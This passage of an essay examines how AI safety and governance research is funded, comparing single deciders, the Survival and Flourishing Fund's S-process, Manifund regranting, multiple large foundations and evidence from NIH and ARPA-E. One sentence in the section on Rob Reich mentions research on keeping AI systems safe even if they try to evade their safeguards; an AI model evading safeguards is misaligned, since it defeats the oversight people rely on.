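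The result depends heavily on the funders judging independently. If all five always think alike, asking the other four adds nothing, and the chance falls back to 20 percent. If they share one opinion half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 67.2, or about 44 percent. If they share an opinion 90 percent of the time, it is about 25 percent. Five foundations whose staff came from the same circle of friends and read the same forums would be only slightly more open to unusual work than one.

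The 67 percent also assumes that each funder can afford everything it likes. With a fixed amount of money, several funders can support more kinds of projects than one can, though not more projects in total. For example, ten unpopular approaches to AI governance might each have ten researchers who want grants, with enough money for 20 grants in total. Each decider has a 20 percent chance of taking any given approach seriously, and rejects every proposal based on the others. On average, one decider would support two approaches with ten grants each. Five deciders with four grants each would together support between six and seven approaches, with about three grants for each approach.

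A decider who thinks an approach is confused will probably think so again next year, so its supporters can't improve their chances much by applying again and need a different decider. For the charge that concentrated funding narrows research, this persistence matters more than the odds for any single proposal.

Harmful proposals also benefit from having more separate funders. If each of five funders has a 20 percent chance of backing a damaging project, the project has a 67 percent chance of getting money from at least one of them, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Funders can presumably recognise some of the danger, so their chance of backing a harmful project should be lower. If it is 5 percent, a five-person committee voting by majority would approve the project about 0.1 percent of the time, a single decider 5 percent of the time, and at least one of five separate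 funders about 23 percent of the time.

Whether the extra good projects are worth the extra bad ones depends on how much harm the bad ones do. If good heterodox proposals and harmful ones are equally common, five funders do best on these numbers when a typical harmful project does less than about 2.7 times as much harm as a typical good one does good. The committee does best above about 2.9 times, and a single decider does best only in the narrow range between. Other assumptions would change these thresholds, but the example gives no general reason to prefer one decider. Several funders also look better for most governance research, which at worst produces a mistaken paper. The case for them is weaker for a campaign to pass a law that might make a catastrophe more likely.

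### How one enthusiast can carry a grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to get some of the benefits of having several people decide how to spend one donor's money. It uses a method called the S-process, for "simulation process", and the donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

A changing group of "recommenders" reads the applications. Each recommender specifies how much good each additional amount of money would do at each organisation. An algorithm then distributes money on behalf of each recommender in turn, according to that person's valuations (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Tallinn decides how much to rely on each recommender, sees what grants would result, and can make final changes.

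Letting recommenders take turns choosing grants can fund unusual projects that would lose if their scores were averaged. Suppose one of three recommenders gives the first $100,000 for an unusual project 10 points and the other two give it 0, while all three give a familiar project 6. The unusual project averages 3.3, so it loses. If the recommenders take turns, its supporter can fund it. The other two can argue against the grant but can't outvote the supporter.

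The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the S-Process as favouring grants that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". Recommenders may publicly disown a grant, which the fund then marks with an asterisk. In 2025 at least two Recommenders disowned a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio, but the fund still included it in its final list.

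The fund also averages everyone's valuations to create an artificial recommender, which shows roughly what a compromise would have funded. In 2025 this averaged recommender allocated nothing to 57 of the 88 entries. Thirty of the 88 received money from only one of the round's three panels, or "tracks", and nothing from the average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1,561,000 from one track, $46,000 from another and nothing from the average. The largest averaged allocations went to FAR AI, GovAI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, all established organisations.

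These figures exaggerate the difference. The averaged recommender had only $3.58 million of the round's $34.33 million, so it would have given many organisations nothing in any case. It also had less reason to support an organisation once someone else had funded it generously. Each track has three or six members, so money from one track may reflect more than one person's enthusiasm.

The clearest examples of added variety come from the Fairness Track, whose members consider how AI might help people with little power. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $326,000 for Brown University's AI Governance Lab and $365,000 for the computer scientist Emma Pierson at Berkeley, all from the Fairness Track. A year later, the track was the only backer of Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, which received $170,000. These grants were unrestricted,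 so the records don't show what the researchers studied. Still, they look much closer to what critics such as Raji want than any of Good Ventures' published AI grants.

In one earlier round, the fund distributed $9.6 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served as a recommender several times, thought that any one of the recommenders, given the whole amount, would have returned a substantial part of it because they could not find enough worthwhile projects. Together they found uses for almost all of it.

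Mowshowitz also noticed how similar the recommenders were. The fund has no formal connection to effective altruism, but he found that reputations and relationships within the movement strongly influenced the decisions. Most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism. By his account, the recommenders judged separately but were not very independent of one another.

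### Who controls the process

Tallinn supplies the money, sets out his priorities and makes the final decisions, and the 2025 round shows how much this can matter. The fund had expected to distribute $2 million to $4 million through each of its two specialised tracks. The Freedom Track, which funds work to prevent AI from concentrating power, ended with $13.99 million and the Fairness Track with $1.8 million. The Fairness Track's recommenders may have found fewer projects they wanted to fund, or Tallinn may have been more persuaded by the other recommenders, but either way the amounts depended on his judgement.

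The organisers can also rule out grants before any enthusiast can back them. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, told Austin Chen of the funding nonprofit Manifund in 2026 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had become risk averse and had blocked its early "speculation grants" to advocacy organisations. He guessed that this had delayed $3 million to $10 million for about 25 groups. The fund says that an applicant normally needs a speculation grant to enter the main round, although more than 95 percent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in the past had received one.

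In 2026 the fund tried to reach work it used to miss by adding separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own expert recommenders and an expected $2 million to $4 million.

A more serious difficulty is time. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender in the 2026 round, reports that the organisers had promised about 30 hours of work but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to glance at and score 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or roughly 20 seconds each. The recommender read none of the applications in full, partly because they were so long. Some recommenders entered valuations that did not match their real opinions, and nobody was responsible for following an organisation from year to year.

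The fund replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they divided up the closer investigations. Thirty hours would still allow only 36 minutes for each of the 50. Unfamiliar ideas usually take longer to understand, so hurried judges may miss the proposals that the process is meant to rescue. Karnofsky's program officers had an advantage here because they spent years on one subject.

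The critic liked letting several perspectives each support their own favourites. By the post's estimate, the fund's grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money. Habryka told Chen that he wanted to let recommenders specialise and to hold rounds every quarter. He also wanted donors to see which grants an extra $1 million would pay for before deciding whether to give it. Lightcone Commons, the programme he later announced, will be a chance to try this.

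### Giving the budget away

Regranting goes further, because the funder hands budgets to individuals and lets them choose the grants. Manifund (2025) announced ten regrantors with at least $100,000 each, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Joel Becker of METR. Manifund had raised $2.25 million for the year.

Manifund's regrantors each make grants alone and under their own names. Manifund uses this system for reasons similar to Karnofsky's. It wants to encourage speculative grants, avoid the problems of review by committee, and back people more than projects. It can also get money to a recipient in less than a week. The regrantors publish an explanation of each grant, which can help an unknown researcher attract other donors. Manifund thinks early public comments from two regrantors probably helped the research group Timaeus raise more from SFF.

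Manifund usually avoids regrantors who are already grantmakers or who can easily recommend grants to a large donor. It also looks for people in different cities, subjects and kinds of organisation. Both policies should make the regrantors' judgements more independent of Coefficient Giving's. But all ten regrantors come from AI safety, and Manifund looks for people with a record of good taste in the field's projects, which a scholar of welfare law, for example, would have trouble building.

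The amounts are also small. Regrantors typically give $5,000 to $50,000, and the $2.25 million was less than 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. One of these grants can pay for someone to spend a few months testing an odd idea. To build a research centre around it, that person would still have to persuade a larger funder.

### What short-term recommenders can do

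In May 2026 Muehlhauser urged people to apply for grantmaking jobs at Coefficient Giving. If it hired one fewer person, he wrote, millions of dollars would usually sit in an account for another year. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had been an SFF recommender in 2024, found this puzzling. SFF recruits people for a month or two, many without long experience in AI safety, and they distribute millions of dollars using fairly commonsense judgements. If that works, Alexander asked, why couldn't Coefficient Giving do the same? If it doesn't, he argued, SFF might be doing harm and should stop.

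Alexander named five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It might want to rely less on Coefficient Giving. More money might do some good there, but less than Coefficient Giving could do with it elsewhere. Or it might have found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient Giving's staff might not have had time to reassess its needs.

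He added that many of SFF's grantees were groups that Coefficient Giving had funded before and was happy to fund generously. In a few other cases, he knew things that made him doubt the grant, and he wondered whether recommenders with more time and context would have made the same choice. He also said his new staff would mostly be doing strategy and active grantmaking, rather than judging applications as SFF's recommenders do.

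Muehlhauser's answer explains why temporary recommenders could not replace his team. A recommender who works for two months can't track an organisation's finances or learn what its former employees think of it. But SFF's recommenders have the job of choosing among applications, and his answer is weaker evidence that they do this badly. Recognising that an unpopular argument deserves a year's salary may not require knowing an organisation that well, and someone from outside the usual circle might do it better.

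Alexander's five examples were all well-known organisations, and Coefficient Giving had already funded most of them, so the exchange was a poor test of who backs unusual ideas. A better test would be to give applications that Coefficient Giving had rejected to recommenders who did not know about the rejections, and see which applications at least one of them strongly supported.

Someone else in the discussion suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each applicant. That would help recommenders avoid paying for work that Coefficient Giving was about to fund anyway. But if Muehlhauser also passed on his doubts about particular groups, the recommenders would probably come to share them, and SFF would be less likely to fund an applicant he had turned down.

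## The case for several large funders instead of one

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets several people recommend grants, but one donor still makes the final decision. A more ambitious proposal is to have several large funders, each with its own money and staff.

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, argued for this in 2026 by comparing two worlds. In one, Coefficient Giving doubles in size. In the other, it stays as it is and a second organisation of the same size works alongside it. Lewars would choose the second. Both worlds have the same amount of money to give away, so defenders of concentrated funding can't reply that the alternative is a smaller field.

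Lewars was writing about philanthropy broadly. He drew many of his examples from global health and did not discuss AI governance research separately. He also declared a conflict of interest, because he runs an advisory firm for major donors and manages a global health fund, both of which could gain if donors spread their money more widely. He told readers to discount his argument accordingly.

### One buyer

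Lewars compares Coefficient Giving to the only buyer in a market. The usual example is a town with one employer, which can pay low wages because workers have nowhere else to go. The comparison fits a researcher whose idea the funder dislikes, because no rival of similar size can make a better offer. It doesn't fit the size of grants, because a foundation lacks an employer's reason to pay as little as possible, and Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its best grantees to ask for more.

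Whether a field's funding is too concentrated depends on more than the number of funders. Lewars asks whether anyone else could become a grantee's main funder if the current one withdrew. For example, Epoch AI's latest grant from Coefficient Giving is worth about $23 million a year. By one tally of AI safety funders, Longview Philanthropy gave about $60 million in 2025, so replacing that grant would have taken nearly two-fifths of its giving. The same tally lists Longview's expected giving for 2026 as $350 million, and the grant would take less than 7 percent of that.

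Lewars wrote that Coefficient Giving almost always gives at least ten times as much as any other AI safety funder. On these figures, it gave about seven times as much as Longview in 2025 and will give about three times as much in 2026. Funding is still concentrated, but more grantees may soon be able to apply elsewhere.

Lewars sees five problems with the present arrangement:

1. Grantees depend on one decision. A single program officer, who may be quite unsure, can all but determine whether an organisation survives.
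2. The funder's blind spots become everyone's, because nobody of similar size can step in.
3. A scandal or a fall in the funder's assets would hurt the whole field at once.
4. One organisation is unlikely to be good at every kind of grant. A $100,000 grant to a new group needs a quick decision and a tolerance for failure, while a $100 million grant needs a long investigation.
5. The largest funder influences which causes and organisations get evaluated at all, and smaller funders usually follow its assessments.

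A field could depend on one fortune, or serve small applicants badly, and still study a wide range of questions. The other three problems bear more directly on whether research has narrowed.

Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. This is useful evidence that a funder can influence grantees without telling them what to do. But it is one adviser's recollection, and he doesn't say which fields the organisations worked in. People in most organisations also wonder what their largest funder will think. With two large funders they would wonder about both, though a plan that one disliked might appeal to the other.

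A second funder also makes it less risky for a grantee to displease the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder has a 10 percent chance of dropping a good grantee at each renewal. A grantee with one funder then has a 10 percent chance of losing all its funding. If two funders each pay half and decide independently, the grantee has an 18 percent chance of losing half its funding and only a 1 percent chance of losing all of it. The expected loss is 10 percent of the budget either way, but an organisation can often survive losing half its income and rarely all of it.

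Coefficient Giving gave an example of its own blind spots in October 2025, when it admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable. It said it was trying to catch up and was glad that a separate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already supported some of this work. Its staff would probably take longer to notice a similar mistake in a field they followed less closely than technical safety.

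Lewars's main historical example is less convincing. In 2006 Warren Buffett pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building his own foundation. Lewars thinks two foundations would have brought more variety, and points out that Buffett has since dropped the Gates Foundation from his plans. But nobody knows what a Buffett foundation would have funded, and Lewars does not claim that worries about concentration were Buffett's main reason for doing so.

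### What happened when nuclear security lost its largest funder

The MacArthur Foundation, which helped pay for the 1991 task force on loose Soviet weapons, supported research on nuclear policy for decades. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, its grants between 2015 and 2020 alone came to $100 million. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field.

The foundation's main goal was to end production of the material used in nuclear weapons, and eliminate existing stockpiles, by 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the foundation's board acknowledged that grantees had made a difference in many areas but no longer saw a way to reach that goal. Several grantees thought this was the wrong test, because arms control usually takes decades.

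Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, with nearly a third (about $15 million) coming from MacArthur. Longview planned to enter the field with about $10 million a year, which would leave a gap of about $5 million after MacArthur's withdrawal. Toma still predicted, with "very high confidence", that the withdrawal would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of experts.

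As it left, the MacArthur Foundation spent about $30 million over three years on final grants and helped grantees look for other donors. Even so, Rachel Bronson, who led the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the exit "disruptive" in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said his organisation was stable and would adjust.

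The MacArthur Foundation also paid for an evaluation, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), based on interviews with 68 people. Ten of the field's main organisations had received flexible grants to help them through the change, and nearly half found some replacement money. Most still worried about keeping up their work.

Some of the last grants were meant to bring in new people and support research that challenged deterrence theory, the idea that countries avoid nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. If this was common, the field lost some of its newest perspectives first. But only a few grantees reported it, and the interviews ended in July 2024, too early to test Toma's prediction.

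The MacArthur Foundation provided about a third of philanthropic funding for nuclear security before it left the field, and the Carnegie Corporation was another of the largest donors. If Good Ventures provides more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, an equally sudden exit would do more damage than MacArthur's did. However, AI safety has been attracting new donors, whereas nuclear security already had few when MacArthur left.

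### Whether a dominant foundation earns its privileges

In *Just Giving*, the political scientist Rob Reich asks how a democracy should regard people who give away money for public purposes. A foundation can influence public life without having to win votes or customers, and in the United States taxpayers subsidise it. Reich thinks foundations can still be justified in a democracy.

In Boston Review, he offered two reasons. Governments tend to pay for what the majority wants, so donors with varied tastes can support things that only a minority values. He called this argument from pluralism plausible but not conclusive, since ordinary people's donations might provide much of the same variety. He preferred the argument from discovery. Like Karnofsky, he thought foundations could take risks that governments and companies avoid, including on experiments that last decades.

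Reich writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a successful experiment should end with a government or the market adopting it, as American towns did with the public libraries that Andrew Carnegie helped to build. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical grants fit this pattern. It paid for Cybench, a test of AI systems' hacking abilities that evaluators now use before companies release new models. It also backed Redwood Research's early work on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to evade their safeguards, which the British government's AI Security Institute has since taken up.

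Good Ventures therefore does fairly well as a source of discovery. It adds variety to what governments fund, and it was paying for work on AI risk years before most of them took an interest. But Reich expects foundations to discover more because there are many of them, with different donors trying different approaches. One foundation can pay for a hundred experiments, but they will all reflect its own priorities, so an alternative to Good Ventures has to come from other funders.

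Reich does not object to large foundations, and would require each to have at least $10 million or $50 million so that it could afford serious experiments. When some critics wanted to cap foundations' assets at $5 billion or $15 billion, he replied in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that this was not a pressing concern so long as foundations served pluralism and discovery. The Gates Foundation gave away about $3 billion a year, while American governments spent more than $600 billion on schools. That comparison is less reassuring for AI safety, where one foundation may provide more than half of the philanthropic money, although its share would be smaller if government and company spending were included.

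He also suggested that large foundations should review one another's strategies, much as academics review one another's research. A dominant funder would find that difficult, because the grantees it could ask need its money and smaller funders may rely on its advice.

In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings questioned whether democracies should rely on rich people for either benefit. She suggested public grants, with juries or lotteries choosing the winners. Reich answered that politicians interfere with public research money, citing a Senate vote to stop most federal funding of political science. Saunders-Hastings's objection applies to Lewars's proposal too, because five billionaires might still overlook a problem that mostly affects poor people.

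### What a second funder would cost

Lewars concedes that a single funder has advantages. Coefficient Giving has years of experience, and a new foundation would probably make worse grants at first. Two organisations would need two sets of managers and specialists. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so the new foundation might hire them away from the old one. The two could also pay for the same project by mistake, and both would have to spend time avoiding that.

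Lewars thinks these short-term drawbacks are worth accepting for a healthier field later. This argument is harder to make to people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years, since they may think a new foundation won't have time to learn. Lewars replies that existing organisations can't grow fast enough to spend all the money that newly rich AI employees may give away. He doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year.

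Coefficient Giving is already growing at about that rate. It directed just over $1 billion in 2025 and, Smith reports, is on track for $2 billion in 2026. But in July it raised its planned 2026 giving on GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. About half of its giving for 2026 could therefore depend on another organisation's research, which supports Lewars's view that one team can grow only so fast.

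The strongest objection to Lewars's case is that new foundations may hire people who think like the old one's staff. Extra funders add little variety if they all make the same judgements, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Lewars answers that there is plenty of talent elsewhere, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs.

This answer works better for global health than for AI governance, because few aid workers know much about AI policy. A new funder of AI governance research could look for people who have worked in consumer protection, administrative law or arms control. But new donors often ask people they know for advice, and someone who made a fortune at an AI company may know mostly the same people as Coefficient Giving's staff.

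### When the most optimistic funder decides

Another drawback of having more funders is the greater chance that one of them will back something harmful, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can act alone. In the 1850s, many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one of them, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, believing that a few could do little harm, and they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. His decision alone was enough, no matter how many other landowners would have thought it a bad idea.

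The paper has a simple model of this problem. Each person estimates an action's true value but makes a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a project would do 1 unit of harm. A funder will back the project only if the funder's error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16 percent. The table gives the formula's results for different numbers of funders, and for a project that would do twice as much harm.

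| Independent funders | Chance that someone backs a project with 1 unit of harm | Chance with 2 units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 15 | 93% | 29% |

Lewars expects fewer than 15 funders to become large enough to matter, and rightly argues that a small group is safer than a hundred. But on these assumptions, even with 15 funders, at least one would almost certainly fund a moderately harmful project. The risk would be much lower with the two funders he proposes.

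A second funder also makes good projects less likely to go unfunded. A single funder would wrongly reject 16 percent of projects worth 1 unit of benefit, but two independent funders would both reject only about 2.5 percent. A second funder therefore raises the chance that someone backs the harmful project by 13 percentage points, and lowers the chance that everyone rejects the good one by the same amount. If good and harmful proposals of these sizes are equally common, the two effects cancel out. The case for a second funder is stronger if good proposals are more common, as they probably are in research.

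Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. People can share their evidence before anyone acts. They can also allow for the curse, as a sensible bidder allows for the fact that auction winners have often overestimated the item's value. In one version of the model, if there are two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 instead of zero, and if there are four, the threshold is 1. Finally, people can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, perhaps by a vote.

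One of the remedies proposed by Bostrom and colleagues gives the decision to one person, although Lewars writes that none does. If everyone lets the tallest person decide, the group is no longer biased towards acting, because that person is as likely to underestimate the action's value as to overestimate it. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that nothing would correct the tallest person's mistakes, and a majority vote does better in their model. This remedy therefore gives defenders only a limited argument for a single funder.

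The remedies can also go too far. If every funder refused to support anything another had rejected, each would have a veto, and unusual research would do even worse than it does with one funder. Funders could avoid this by deferring to one another only on projects whose harm would be hard to undo, and deciding for themselves on ordinary research.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history may not support conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting alone has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures, or that people in the past faced so much pressure to conform that a little recklessness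 helped. The second explanation could apply to a field where most researchers want money from the same foundation.

### What the two sides still disagree about

Coefficient Giving does not defend being the only large funder. In 2024 Muehlhauser hoped that several funders as large as Good Ventures would work on catastrophic risks from AI, with different strengths and strategies. He welcomed new funders even if they did not share his organisation's priorities or work with it.

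In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically find opportunities for other donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the next AI safety grant Good Ventures would make. Some were in areas Good Ventures did not want to support, and others involved organisations that wanted most of their money to come from elsewhere. If a group will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has sometimes formally matched other donors' gifts to encourage such giving.

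The estimate comes from an organisation that advises donors and wants to attract more of them, so donors should treat it with some caution. If it is roughly right, though, good projects are missing out on funding because there are too few funders, even though the main funder's budget is growing quickly.

Both sides want more donors, but it is less clear that both want more organisations deciding what to fund. Berger reports that in 2025 Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic executives and says much of the new AI wealth will probably go to it and the OpenAI Foundation. If those donors give through Coefficient Giving, grantees will depend less on the Moskovitz fortune, but the same staff will find and assess most of the projects.

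Coefficient Giving can reply that these other donors declined most of its recommendations, as Muehlhauser said in 2024. It can add that it introduces these donors to Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which do their own research. Lewars wants donors to expand medium-sized funders or start new ones so that somebody besides Coefficient Giving has the staff and money to search for projects, but he doesn't want Coefficient Giving to shrink.

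For AI governance research, it also matters where a new funder's money comes from. Lewars thinks the OpenAI Foundation and the founders of Anthropic are among the few who could match Good Ventures. Their ties to AI companies, which would hardly matter if they were paying for malaria nets, matter a great deal if they fund research on whether governments should restrict those companies. Their fortunes could also fall together, so a grantee might lose two funders at once.

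A large foundation whose money came from another industry would avoid much of this problem. Hewlett, Sloan and MacArthur have begun to support work on AI safety or governance, but none yet appears to give enough to replace Good Ventures as the main funder of its largest grantees.

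## What studies of science funding show

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of AI governance grants to find out whether heterodox work, which most people in its field reject, does best with a panel, a single decider or several separate funders. The nearest evidence comes from a few studies of what AI researchers work on, and from much larger studies of medicine and energy technology.

### What AI researchers study

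*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers from leading AI companies with papers from major American universities. Only the academics now work on ethics and bias, such as systematic, unjustified differences in a model's answers. This fits the view that funding affects which questions researchers study, since a company has little to gain from publishing evidence that its product is biased. Another possible explanation is that people who care about bias prefer to work at universities.

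On some other subjects the difference is small, even though university researchers can apply to many more funders than company researchers can. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' papers covered high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical and financial uses of AI.

Cost may be part of the reason. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on the views of experts in AI safety and ethics, reports that a paper that needs only computing can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Its examples of grant programmes that favoured technical work come from OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. The company and the government left the same gap, though they have quite different reasons for funding research. Small donors couldn't easily fill it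 either, unless they pooled their money.

### How reviewers score novel ideas

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. The experimenters recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what anyone else thought of it.

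To measure novelty, the experimenters had a librarian describe each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. They then ranked the proposals by the share of each one's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in about 21 million published articles.

The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones, after adjustments for the topic, the author's publication record and features such as the number of references. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

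This is the best direct evidence that experts mark down unusual ideas, but it has two weaknesses. First, the finding depends on the adjustments. They are reasonable, since they compare authors with similar records who work on similar topics, but without them the gap shrinks to about a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. Second, very novel proposals might deserve lower scores because they are less likely to work, and Boudreau and colleagues could not rule this out.

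The experiment is also weaker evidence against committees than people sometimes assume. The evaluators worked alone, so any bias they had did not come from group discussion, and a single decision-maker with the same training would presumably share it.

A committee needs a way to combine its members' opinions. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (*Choose Your Moments*, 2023) point out that agencies typically average their reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to score consistently high. An agency could therefore fund more unusual work by combining the scores differently, while keeping the same reviewers.

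The experiment also showed that a proposal's score depends on who evaluates it. Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest away, apparently because they saw more of its flaws. When the experimenters ranked the proposals using only the closest expert's score for each, the average proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150. If one person made most of the funding decisions in a field, the results would therefore depend heavily on that person's quirks.

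### Whether panels recognise good research

Panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, look rather better. Up to three reviewers read each application in advance, and the panel discusses the more promising half or so. Every member then scores those applications anonymously. The NIH averages the scores and mostly funds applications in order of average score until the money runs out.

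Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, cite an analysis of 137,215 NIH grants funded over nearly 30 years that supports the use of peer-review panels. After controlling for the applicant's record, experience and institution, a score about 10 points worse on a 100-point scale was associated with 7 percent fewer papers, 15 percent fewer citations, 14 percent fewer patents and 22 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 percent. The difference was largest for the most-cited papers, the opposite of what would be expected if panels could not recognise exceptional research.

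Goldstein and Kearney report that a later, less favourable analysis of the same data found the scores useful only among the best-rated grants, and not for the majority.

Neither analysis can show whether panels turn away heterodox work, because both covered only grants the NIH had funded. If a panel rejected every proposal that challenged the accepted theory of a disease but ranked all the others perfectly, its scores would still predict success very well. Citations also come from the same scientific community as the reviewers, so a paper that most of that community thinks is misguided may receive few citations, at least for a while.

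The records provide slight support for individual discretion. About 1 percent of the funded grants had scores in the worse half of the scale, and NIH staff had apparently made exceptions for them. These grants did better than expected from their scores. But staff who make very few exceptions can save them for cases they feel sure about, and might do less well if they made all the decisions.

### Directors who can overrule the reviewers

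ARPA-E, the U.S. agency for high-risk energy research, routinely lets individuals overrule its reviewers. Each program director sets a technical target and invites proposals. Outside experts score the proposals, but the director decides which to recommend, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. Directors serve three-year terms, so they have little reason to build a record of safe choices.

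Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's files to see what the directors did with this freedom. Between 2009 and 2015 the agency received 1,216 proposals for these programmes and selected 31 percent of them. Goldstein and Kearney worked out which of the 165 finished projects, worth $393 million in total, a panel would have funded. A programme on car batteries, for example, received 74 proposals and funded nine, so they assumed a panel would have funded the nine with the highest average scores.

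By that test, 55 percent of the finished projects would not have been funded. Proposals with better scores were still more likely to be selected, but the directors gave more weight to enthusiastic reviewers than to critical ones. Each extra point in a proposal's highest score (on a five-point scale) raised its chance of selection by about 16 percentage points, while its lowest score made no clear difference. Karnofsky hoped an individual decision-maker would do something close to this.

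It is less clear whether the directors preferred novel ideas. Goldstein and Kearney searched the reviewers' comments for particular words. A proposal that every reviewer called "creative" was 38 percentage points more likely to succeed than one with the same average score that nobody called creative. However, only about 2 percent of reviews used the word, and the much more common "novel" and "new" made no noticeable difference. The directors clearly backed disputed proposals, but reviewers can disagree about a proposal for many reasons besides its originality.

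The projects that a panel would have rejected did about as well as the others in producing papers, patent applications and commercial interest. They did worse in two of 15 comparisons. Projects with a harsh critic were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three results. With 15 comparisons, one or two such differences could appear by chance.

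These results have limits. The panel was hypothetical, and real panellists might have changed their scores after talking to one another. Nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have turned out. The oldest projects were only six years old when the data ended, which is too soon to see whether any transformed the energy system.

ARPA-E's record is also weaker evidence for a single dominant decision-maker than it may seem. Its proposals came from 33 programmes, run by directors who came from research careers and left after a few years. That is a good argument for giving many people their own budgets.

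The directors had also set the goal before anyone applied. A battery director could fund a very unusual battery design, but would have rejected an applicant who thought the agency should study public transport instead. Critics of Good Ventures mostly complain about this kind of exclusion.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one panel member approve a proposal that the others would reject. IFP, a Washington think tank that works on science policy, calls the idea promising and suggests that government agencies pilot it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method has a similar purpose.

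The ARPA-E results are mildly encouraging. If projects with one strong supporter and one strong critic usually do about as well as projects that everybody likes, an agency loses little by occasionally siding with the supporter. But ARPA-E's directors read all the reviews before choosing which supporters to believe, whereas a panellist with a ticket relies only on their own enthusiasm.

A pilot would need to check whether the tickets had any effect. Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* says that existing American programmes for risky science are too small to matter, and that there is no evidence yet that they fund different projects from ordinary programmes. Reviewers may apply their usual standards in these programmes too. An agency could give tickets to a random half of its panels, then ask outsiders who didn't know which panels had tickets to judge how unusual the winning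 proposals were.

For AI governance, the choice of panellists would matter at least as much as the ticket. If every panellist thinks catastrophe is the most important problem, none of them will use a ticket to fund a study of welfare fraud algorithms.

### Freedom after the award

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. The NIH awarded the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it instead. Four years later the method worked, and the reviewers of his next application said they were glad he had not followed their advice. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

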